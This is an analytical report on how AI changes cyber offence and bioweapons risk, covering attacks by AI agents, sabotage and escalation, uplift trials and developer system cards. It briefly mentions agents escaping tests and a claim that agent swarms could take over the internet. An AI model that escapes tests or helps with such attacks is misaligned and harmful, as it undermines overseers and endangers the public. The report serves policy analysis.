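On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed the easily available frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, which had not ended when Kapko reported the figures. Some of the rise may come from investigators learning what to look for, but a near tripling in a month is hard to explain that way alone. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers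 using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

Criminals, as well as governments, have used AI in cyberattacks. According to CyberInsider, Google found that one financially motivated attacker used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large-scale theft of login details in under six hours. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes how an unidentified attacker used Artex in October to steal data from South Korean financial institutions.

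Low-effort, easily detected attacks on many targets suit criminals well because a gang seeking ransom does not care which company pays. If nine victims out of ten have good security, it can collect from the tenth, and if one detects the intrusion, the gang loses little by moving on. Before AI, the number of skilled members in a gang and the hours they worked limited how many companies it could attack. AI agents relax both limits. In the model for non-state attackers, AI raises *a*, the share of willing people who are able to attack, and also lets each of them attack more often.

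Criminals may gain more than states relative to what they could do before. The NCSC says that the frameworks exploit no new kinds of weakness. A large intelligence service could already exploit the known kinds, while a gang with two competent members could do so only slowly. The service may still gain more in absolute terms, because it has enough analysts to make use of 140 compromised organisations at once.

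NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' basic goals but will very probably make them faster and more efficient. If so, the current mix of attackers gives some idea of who will use AI against whom. Financially motivated attackers accounted for 65 per cent of the hands-on intrusions that CrowdStrike recorded in the technology sector, where companies have money and data to steal. According to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, hostile states were behind three-quarters of attacks on British critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, electricity and water, over the past year, and launched 200 in the first five months of 2026. Power and water networks offer thieves less, but they matter to a government that may one day want to put pressure on another.

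A state that steals for revenue benefits from AI in much the same way as a criminal gang, so the line between the two groups is not always clear. Sabin reports that North Korean hackers stole a record sum from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October and probably used automation to move the money and hide its trail.

### Where states keep their lead

Spies often need to stay in a network for years without anyone noticing. CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* reports that the Chinese group it calls Warp Panda entered one victim's network in late 2023 and kept long-term access. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Warp Panda Targets North American Firms in Espionage Campaign* recounts a finding by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that Chinese state hackers using some of the same malware kept their access from at least April 2024 until at least September 2025. An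 AI agent that issues 1,500 commands an hour is the wrong tool for staying unnoticed. An intelligence service that alerts a particular defence ministry may lose a source that took years to develop, whereas a criminal gang that loses one victim can find another.

The hardest operations also require knowledge of the specific target. Ciaran Martin's examples are the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme and Russia's sabotage of the French broadcaster TV5 Monde in 2015. Such operations take years of preparation, skilled people, covert infrastructure, an organisation-wide strategy and some luck. The attackers have to learn which machines the target uses, how its engineers have set them up and what the staff will do when something goes wrong. Much of that information is not on the internet, but a government can send a spy to get it, intercept a delivery or buy the same equipment to practise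 on. AI can help attackers understand a stolen manual, but they still need a way to obtain it.

The gains and the remaining obstacles differ by type of operation.

| Operation | What it requires | What AI saves | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion and mass theft of passwords | Any victims with weak security | Most of the search and the break-in | Mainly criminals, and states that steal for revenue |
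| Spying on many organisations at once | A long list of targets and analysts to use the results | Labour at nearly every stage | Mainly states |
| Hiding in one network for years | Stealth, patience and covert infrastructure | Little so far, because current agents are noisy | States keep their lead |
| Damaging one particular facility | Detailed knowledge of its equipment, rehearsal and timing | Some research and perhaps the first break-in | States keep their lead |

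Only well-run states have this lead. A small or badly organised intelligence service may be no better than a good criminal gang at keeping its people, tools and plans secret for several years. Cheap AI agents give such a government a way to begin spying on a large scale, but not to carry out an operation like Stuxnet.

It is uncertain how long even the best services will stay ahead. Ciaran Martin considers wider access to powerful tools the most worrying change that AI brings, because it improves some malicious capabilities and makes attacks cheaper and easier. Terrorist groups have long wanted serious cyber weapons and have never acquired them, but they might not have to build their own. The Israeli company NSO Group sold Pegasus, spyware of a quality normally associated with the most capable states, to a wide range of customers. If someone sold destructive tools in the same way, a buyer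 could skip much of the preparation, though an attack on a particular plant would still need local knowledge.

### Finding and fixing flaws

A model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner, as NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* notes. For example, security researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to check the code of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. They found two critical flaws and reported them to the language's maintainers, who released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

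A fix protects a website only once its operators install it, and until then attackers can use it to find the flaws. In this case, word of the flaws also leaked early. Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before sites were repaired, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily restricted access to their sites, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts. Two days after the release, CrowdStrike judged that practical obstacles would probably prevent immediate, widespread attacks. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

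The defenders won that race, at least in its first days. A single repair by the maintainers protects every site that installs it, and the defenders had a head start because the first people to find the flaws with AI happened to be honest. Neither advantage helps much where old equipment is hard to update or nobody is responsible for updating it. The NCSC says in *Cyber chief* (2026) that buying "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover longstanding weaknesses. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects AI-assisted attacks on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028.

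Many practitioners nevertheless think ordinary security can handle most of the threat. The NCSC says good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne told Johnson that people who expect AI to hack everything and then control everything are not reasoning carefully. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency, recommends limiting AI agents' permissions and watching for unusual behaviour. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, Ciaran Martin replied that this was "not a credible warning". Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, survive online or escape the police.

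These practitioners make a strong case that the attacks seen so far are preventable, but organisations may still fail to prevent them. Horne has said that far too many serious incidents still happen because the basics are missing, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That was already true before attackers had agents to look for the gaps. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, Martin reports, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Advice that relies on agents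 being noisy could easily go out of date that quickly.

Good basic security also works better against criminals, who can move on to another company, than against a government that wants one ministry's secrets. The government has no substitute target, and it can wait for somebody to make a mistake.

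## Whether AI-enabled hacking makes major powers more likely to sabotage each other

A government that has broken into a rival's electricity company can copy files, leave itself a way back in or cut off the power. AI makes the break-in easier, but what the government does next depends on what it hopes to gain and how it expects the rival to respond. Governments are using AI to spy more, as the Vapor Panda and Taiwan intrusions showed. Low-level sabotage, which causes costly but temporary damage, also seems to be growing. However, the main suspect in the recent cases is Iran rather than a major power, and there is little sign that the attackers needed AI. There is no good evidence that nuclear powers have become readier to cripple each other's power, water, finance, food or military networks.

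### How cheaper hacking could lead to sabotage

If sabotaging one target takes a team of specialists a year, a government will choose only a few important targets. If AI agents do much of the work, less important targets become worth attacking too. Nobody knows how far the cost of an attack has fallen, partly because there was no agreed figure to begin with. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that estimates of what an offensive operation costs vary by a factor of a million.

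When each attack takes less work, a state can also attack many places at once. A hundred towns without clean water would put pressure on a national government in a way that one town would not. Many of these targets use the same equipment, so attackers who have learned to tamper with one can reuse much of what they know on others. FAI's *America's Sewer Systems are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued 713 warnings about industrial equipment relevant to water systems between 2010 and July 2026. More than half concerned products from four companies.

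AI may also make attackers harder to identify. Criminals and several governments now use the same hacking frameworks, so an investigator who finds traces of one learns little about who used it. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products, which deprives investigators of a source of evidence.

A government that has broken into a rival's network may lose its access when the owner repairs the flaw, changes the password or replaces the machine. If it expects to lose access next month, it has a reason to use it this month. AI could strengthen this incentive, because defenders use it to find and close openings sooner. It could also weaken the incentive, because an attacker's AI agents could watch the target and look for a new way in whenever an old one closed.

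The pressure to attack first would be greatest in a crisis. Suppose two powers have hidden access to each other's military networks, and each knows the other could disrupt its radar or supply trains in the first hour of a war. A government that waits may lose the systems it needs to respond, so both might consider a preemptive attack even if neither wanted a war. Each would also struggle to tell the other's preparations for an attack from ordinary spying.

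Low cost, many targets and anonymity could encourage sabotage at any time. The prospect of losing access to a rival's systems and the fear of being attacked first matter mainly once leaders expect a fight.

### Damage that outpaces repair

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, argue that AI-enabled cyber attacks may come to rival physical force. They attribute cyber weapons' poor military record to the limits of human hackers. Analysts can study only so many targets, a team can run only a few campaigns at once, and it needs time to replace a method that the enemy has discovered. AI agents could ease all of these limits. Agents could also make threats more credible. At present, a state that reveals a cyber weapon to frighten a rival also shows the rival what to repair. A state with a system that kept finding new methods could reveal one and still have others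 to use.

Their central idea is to compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Suppose attackers disable ten substations a day and engineers restore eight. The number out of service grows by two a day and reaches 60 after a month, even though the engineers can repair every one. If the engineers restored 12 a day, no backlog would build up. Some damage takes much longer to repair. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, a cyber attack physically destroyed a 27-ton generator. A replacement for the largest kind of transformer takes between 18 months and three years to arrive.

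The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the attackers can keep disabling ten substations a day. AI agents can issue commands quickly, but each new outage requires access to another substation or renewed access to one that engineers have just restored. During repairs, the engineers can block the route the attackers used, disconnect equipment from the internet and operate some of it by hand. After the first few days, the attackers may therefore disable fewer substations a day while the engineers restore more.

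Bahrami and colleagues answer the objection that AI also helps defenders by arguing that attackers choose when and where to strike and need only one way in, while purchasing and compliance rules slow defenders down. These are good reasons to expect more break-ins, but they do not show that the damage will last. The paper also acknowledges that there is no complete public example of an AI-enabled strategic cyber campaign. Four of its five authors work for Cisco or Dreadnode, companies with a commercial interest in AI security.

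### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer offers a less hopeful explanation of cyber's record in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Hackers have to make somebody else's system do what its owner does not want, and they have to prepare in secret. Maschmeyer judges such operations by three qualities:

- Speed is how quickly the attackers can prepare and carry out the operation.
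- Intensity is how much harm it does.
- Control is how well the attackers can direct the system and confine the effects to what they intended.

In cyber sabotage, a gain in speed, severity or control usually means a loss in the other two. Attackers who hurry know less about the target system, so their effects tend to be weak or unintended. Severe effects require deeper access, which takes longer to get and gives the victim more chances to discover the attackers.

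Russia's attacks on Ukraine illustrate the problem. In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers, but engineers restored it within hours by operating switches manually. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread quickly from Ukrainian accounting software and did far more harm, but its makers could not control where it went. It caused an estimated $10 billion of damage around the world, some of it to companies in Russia.

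AI helps attackers most with speed, since agents can get deep into a network in minutes. It increases intensity by letting attackers reach many weakly defended places, but it does much less for an attack on one well-protected power station. It helps least with control, because an agent that improvises is harder to predict than a program that follows fixed steps, as the escapes from tests showed. A government that wants to hurt a nuclear rival only a little needs control most. A small blackout intended as a warning could look like the start of a war if it spread to hospitals or air bases.

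Bahrami and colleagues think that AI eases all three limits, but they leave open whether it removes the trade-off or only reduces it. They cite, as evidence on control, Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, which a former chief of staff said had raised output from about 50 targets a year to 100 a day. This shows a gain in speed, but it is poor evidence that malware will stay inside the network its makers meant to attack. Their formal definition of control also differs from Maschmeyer's. It covers whether a state can repeat its attacks and whether rivals take the threat seriously, and AI could improve both without preventing another NotPetya.

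### What past attacks achieved

Stuxnet, which American and Israeli agencies reportedly built, is the best-known case of malware damaging another state's equipment. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated from inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. But Ivanka Barzashka examined the inspectors' figures in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) and found that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the period when the worm was supposedly destroying machines.

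In 2012, the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials estimated Stuxnet had set the programme back by 18 months to two years. Both findings could be true, because Iran might have grown its capacity faster without the attack. But nobody can observe what Iran would otherwise have done, and officials who had approved the operation had reason to judge it favourably. Even on their estimate, one of the most sophisticated cyber attacks ever discovered only delayed the programme.

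The attackers also lost their method after Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz, because security researchers analyzed it and published their findings in 2010. A victim who finds a piece of malware can often block it everywhere, whereas using one bomb does not stop the next from working. AI could help the attackers replace a lost method more quickly, but it would not restore surprise, since a government that has suffered one attack looks harder for the next.

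Russia had strong reasons to use its best cyber weapons when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems as the invasion began, but users could replace them. Bahrami and colleagues say the opening cyber attacks on communications and energy were limited in scale and that Ukraine recovered quickly. Russia then relied on missiles and drones for destruction, while its hackers mostly gathered intelligence to support those strikes. Cyber attacks have helped more when the attacker was far stronger than the victim. Caracas, for example, briefly lost power as American forces entered Venezuela in January 2026, although even there the soldiers were decisive.

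Bahrami and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from operations against Iran that they attribute to Israel. One in October 2021 disabled about 80 per cent of Iran's more than 4,300 petrol stations. Another in December 2023 disabled about 70 per cent, although Iran had had two years to improve its defences. In June 2025, days after Israel began bombing Iran, hackers reportedly erased data at a bank used by Iran's Revolutionary Guards and destroyed $90 million held by a cryptocurrency exchange.

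A capable state can evidently repeat sabotage when it chooses. However, the first petrol station attack came years before AI agents could hack, and the paper infers AI's role largely from Israel's use of AI in other intelligence and military work. It also reports no confirmed change in Iran's behaviour. Unlike China, Russia and the United States, Iran could not threaten nuclear retaliation.

Lohn reviews dozens of arguments about cyber conflict and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer on whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Lohn notes that many scholars consider the effects of past cyber attacks small and reversible, and Russia's preference for conventional weapons in Ukraine gives their view some support.

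Cyber attacks may have achieved little so far because they were too difficult, in which case better AI tools should make them more damaging, or because states feared escalation, in which case better tools may change little. Lohn counts the risk of escalation among the factors that favour defenders. Fear of starting a war cannot explain Russia's results in Ukraine, because Russia was already fighting one. The difficulty of cyber attacks and the availability of missiles explain them better. But fear of escalation probably matters more between the United States and China. Neither is known to have attacked the other's power grid, though both have some of the world's best hackers.

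More hacking might even reduce the pressure for war, as Schram argues of limited attacks in general. Lohn cites a similar suggestion by Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, who describe cyber operations as a "pressure release valve". If so, more low-level sabotage would not be a sign that crippling attacks were coming.

### Access held for a crisis

A state can also prepare to sabotage a rival without doing any damage. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies announced that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam, which has major American military bases. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies said that the choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage and concluded that the group was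 preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war.

China denied responsibility in public. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present took them as an admission and a warning about Taiwan. The United States has reportedly made similar preparations. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American hackers had placed potentially crippling code inside Russia's power grid.

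China kept its access for five years without using it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that states must use their access before it expires. China either found ways to renew it or thought it more useful in reserve. Such access may deter the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan if American leaders believe that intervention would bring blackouts at home. It could also make a crisis more dangerous. If American investigators found new intrusions at several ports while Chinese warships were putting to sea, the president might conclude that an attack had begun.

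AI could let a state hold access to many more networks, which would increase both the deterrent and the danger. But AI might not suit this work yet. Volt Typhoon stayed hidden by using tools already on its victims' machines, whereas today's AI agents produce a lot of detectable activity.

### Freezers and water systems in 2026

In the most visible recent sabotage, attackers changed the defrosting settings of refrigeration equipment at about 700 sites in France, most of them supermarkets, on the night of 11 October 2026. A French government report, CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), describes large losses of food and at least 15 fires. One supermarket owner estimated that the national cost could reach tens of millions of euros, according to AsiaOne's *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026).

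Three weeks later a second wave reached businesses in at least 11 European countries, along with three sites of France's national blood service. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) credits independent monitoring with saving the stored medical products.

Attackers targeted more than 100 American water systems in July, according to a CISA count reported in Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026). More than 30 of them were in Minnesota (McLaughlin, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). Officials said that water supplies remained safe, according to Ynet's *Iran suspected in cyberattack on US water systems* (2026).

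France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran rejected the charge (Euronews, *Iran rejects France's 'baseless accusations' on fridge cyberattacks*, 2026). It is less clear who carried out the water attacks. American officials suspected Iranian-backed hackers, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026), but as of late August the US government had not formally attributed the attacks. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) treats the attacks as Iranian and prepared over months.

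If Iran was responsible, the war that the United States and Israel began against it in February gave it a stronger motive than cheap hacking did. ECFR's *Fridges to fighter bases* (2026) describes Iran as broadening its options for striking back, including in Europe. A government whose territory has already been attacked has less to fear from retaliation than one at peace. These attacks are therefore good evidence that a weaker state will use sabotage in a war against stronger ones, but we can infer little from them about how China and the United States will treat each other in peacetime.

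Most of the evidence points against AI having played a role. The French report does not mention AI, and Sabin had already found no clear evidence that it was involved. Shahid Kaveh already had programs for finding and controlling industrial equipment by June 2024. DomainTools Investigations calls the method "trivial" because the refrigeration systems were reachable from the internet and still had their default passwords.

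Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) nevertheless argues that AI is making it easier for state-backed hackers to disrupt water and power. It cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. AI may well have that effect in future, because agents are good at finding badly protected equipment and the French case showed how much damage an attacker can do with it.

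### Attribution and retaliation

Investigators usually attribute an attack by comparing it with earlier ones. France relied on four clues. The attackers' servers had also probed industrial equipment in a manner typical of Shahid Kaveh, and the attackers used a scanning tool that the unit favours. A propaganda outlet linked to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October, and investigators found traces of Farsi on the servers. No single clue is conclusive, because another group could copy a technique or plant a few words of Farsi. Together they make a good case, but outsiders cannot fully check it, and DomainTools Investigations notes that nobody has independently verified the evidence.

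Several other explanations circulated before and after France's announcement. A former deputy director of the FBI's cyber division told Sabin that Russia was "a reasonable first suspect" for the November wave. Two pro-Russian groups then claimed responsibility but disclosed nothing that was not already public. The Kremlin called the accusations ridiculous, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Russia denies involvement in cyberattacks on European supermarkets*. Romania's cybersecurity director doubted that any state was involved. The French report covers only October, so the November wave still has no official attribution.

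This confusion puts the major powers at risk even if none of them was involved. If a European government had retaliated against Russia in early November, it might have punished a nuclear-armed country for someone else's sabotage. Such mistakes could become more common as weaker states get better at sabotage.

Attribution also takes time. France took four weeks to name a culprit publicly, although AsiaOne reports that Microsoft had privately linked Iran to the attack at least two weeks earlier. Four weeks is fast enough for sanctions, but in a military crisis leaders might have to decide how to respond within hours.

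AI can help investigators as well as attackers, because a company that runs a commercial model can see how its customers use it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in intrusions, from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data. Hackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no record with a company. AI therefore weakens attribution most when attackers run the model themselves.

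Even correct attribution achieves little if the punishment is mild. After blaming Iran, France summoned the Iranian ambassador, sought European sanctions and requested international arrest warrants (Martin, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, 2026). The United States had already offered up to $10 million for information about Iranian officials connected to attacks on its water utilities in 2023. Neither exposure nor the reward offer stopped the unit involved, which *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (Irish Times, 2026) also links to a wave of attacks on American industrial devices in 2024.

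Nuclear powers have also tolerated some low-level sabotage from each other. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that US Cyber Command had blocked the internet access of a Russian company that spread political propaganda online, around the US elections in November 2018. No wider conflict followed. The damage was small and temporary, and Russia would have risked far more by escalating than it had lost. Cheaper tools could make such operations more common, because each side can expect the other to tolerate them.

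After a crippling attack that killed many people, a government would put far more effort into finding the culprit, and in a crisis it would have only a few suspects. It might also retaliate on evidence too weak for a court. As Bahrami and colleagues recount, the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review declined to promise that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first, because rivals were developing non-nuclear means of doing strategic damage. In the sabotage inequality, the harm from retaliation, R, is then so large that even a small chance of discovery outweighs most possible gains. Making it easier for attackers to hide therefore encourages minor sabotage more than attacks on the scale of a national blackout.

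### Cyber attacks on nuclear command

An attack on the nuclear command network, which warns leaders of incoming missiles and carries their orders to nuclear forces, would be especially dangerous. A common fear is that leaders who thought hackers might disable the network would launch their weapons while they still could.

Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer tested this fear in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), using wargames with 580 players. Teams acted as the leaders of an imaginary nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another nuclear power. The researchers varied whether a team had a secret way to hack the rival's nuclear command, and whether its own command network was vulnerable to hacking. This let them separate the effect of having a cyber weapon from the effect of fearing one.

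Vulnerability encouraged teams to let commanders fire without further orders or to automate part of the launch process, though it did not create an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Either step protects the ability to retaliate but makes an accidental launch more likely. Having a cyber weapon was more dangerous, because teams became overconfident in it and were more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces, which could lead to nuclear use that neither side had planned.

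The games did not test AI, and real leaders might be more cautious than players, who do not have to live with the consequences. But the results suggest that leaders who trust their own cyber weapons are a greater danger than leaders who fear the enemy's. Leaders now have good reason to distrust these weapons, since an operation may fail, spread too far or depend on access that the enemy has just cut off. An AI system that gave a president a dozen possible ways into a rival's command network could remove much of that doubt, even if all of them would fail when tried.

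## Biology: how far AI helps small groups

Fearon's warning about individuals who would release a deadly pathogen matters only if some of them could make one. So far AI has greatly improved how beginners do on written tasks, but its effect on what they can do in a laboratory is smaller and much less certain. Newer models do give better advice than the ones researchers have tested in laboratories. AI can answer questions about making a biological weapon, but somebody still has to do the experiments, which means working with living material, waiting days or weeks for a result, and then guessing why an experiment failed. A hacker, by contrast, can try thousands of commands in a day and see at once which ones worked.

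### What a small group has to overcome

Many of the experts interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI (Righetti, 2025), said that no single technical obstacle stops every attempt at a biological attack. They compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, which an attacker gets through only where the holes line up. A group faces roughly six obstacles, and AI lowers some of them much more than others.

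| Obstacle | What the group has to do | How much AI can help |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understand the science and choose a workable plan | A great deal, by finding and explaining published research |
| Hands-on skill | Do delicate laboratory work reliably | Somewhat, by giving instructions and interpreting results, though the user still has to practise |
| Materials | Obtain equipment and supplies, including some that sellers check | Little, beyond general planning |
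| Testing | Find out whether the product does what the group wants | Somewhat, because software can make predictions that an experiment must then confirm |
| Delivery | Expose the intended victims | Little, though an infection that spreads by itself makes this step easier |
| Secrecy | Work for months without anyone noticing | Somewhat, because a chatbot can replace an adviser who might talk |

As with hacking, a commercial chatbot can also endanger a group's secrecy, unless the group runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

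Most of this help comes from chatbots. Biological design tools, which scientists train on genetic sequences and protein structures to propose new ones, mainly help experts. In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced they had made 16 new viruses designed by an AI program, as Peter Bergen (2026) reports for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. None of the viruses causes disease, and some may be useful for killing harmful bacteria. But the experiment shows that a skilled team can now turn a computer's design into a working virus.

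A beginner gains much less from such a tool, because somebody has to judge, make and test its proposals. Bergen gives an example from chemistry. In 2022, scientists rewarded a drug-discovery program for finding poisons instead of medicines, and within hours it had proposed thousands of potentially toxic compounds. The terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin pointed out that this did not mean that anyone could make the compounds or that they would be stable and effective.

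AI agents might operate design tools for beginners who do not understand them, though those beginners would still need a laboratory and the skill to work in one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that connecting a model to other software can make it more capable and can unlock help that the model alone would refuse to give. Developers have begun to test for this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project, using harmless organisms, OpenAI's model could carry out on its own.

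### Early trials and written tests

An uplift study compares people who have AI with similar people who have only the internet. Early studies mostly tested written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists many of them (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In a 2024 exercise by RAND, 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot made no significant difference. A trial that Anthropic ran with 30 experts the same year also found no significant difference. These trials were too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the models were far weaker than today's.

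The results began to change in 2025. Anthropic found that participants using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, which was one reason the company gave the model stricter safeguards. Two small trials in real laboratories had less clear results. One, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift. In the other, with ten, those with AI did somewhat better, but the group was too small to show whether AI was the reason.

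*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, of biology tasks done on computers. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer computing tasks. Those with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The researchers had experts' scores for four of the tests, and beginners with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of them.

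The 4.16-fold improvement started from a low base. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical review of the study, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent, so beginners with AI were still usually wrong. The chatbots often scored higher alone than when beginners used them, which suggests that many participants did not know how to get the best answers from them or did not recognise a good answer.

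### Trials at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had the use of a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that represent the main stages of making a virus, using a harmless substitute. Half, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading chatbots with the usual safety filters switched off, while the rest had only the internet.

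Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. But the chatbot users got further through most of the procedures and finished one basic task about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a chatbot made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range runs from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

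So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virus-makers, but weak evidence that they made no difference. The participants also had an easier job than a terrorist would, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project or hide the work from the police.

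The result surprised people who study the subject. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict it beforehand. The group included virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of those with chatbots to succeed, but only about 5 per cent did. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40 per cent, perhaps because experts forget how hard the work is for a beginner.

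### Why written tests can mislead

Chatbots' test scores had suggested that they would do better. On a virology troubleshooting test, the leading model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. But experts write the questions in such tests and include the details that matter. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention, and may not notice when the chatbot's answer is wrong.

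Some skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Participants who used chatbots more did no better at the one task for which the researchers could check this. Over the weeks, users also found the chatbots less helpful.

Researchers often call this practical know-how "tacit knowledge", and many people have taken the trial as proof that beginners lack it. A later analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), reviewed the participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks and found another cause of failure. For one task, the original trial had counted 56 of 60 chatbot users as choosing the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main problem.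 The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded.

Choosing the materials could be done at a computer, so a good chatbot should have been able to help. Chatbots in 2025 often gave bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, though perhaps not much more, because people who chose the wrong materials may also have been worse at laboratory work.

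SecureBio also argues that hands-on skill is a weaker barrier than it seems. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish basic techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They say the simplest route to a dangerous result needs only the basic techniques. Hong and colleagues' trial gives this view limited support. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the central tasks, but they did so within 156 hours of laboratory work, and five of them had no help from a chatbot. A security policy that relies on beginners being unable to learn these techniques is unsafe if even a few can learn them that quickly.

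The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques, so it may have left out the people AI helps most. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

### What developers found in 2026

Developers now treat their best models as potentially dangerous if untrained people use them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thinks the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, but it is not certain. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later,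 reaches the same conclusion.

This judgement is compatible with Hong and colleagues' result. Anthropic assessed models more than a year newer, and asked about people with a technical background instead of complete beginners. It was also deciding which safeguards to apply, so it had reason to assume the worst when unsure. Its conclusion is a warning about what the model might do and does not measure how many people would succeed.

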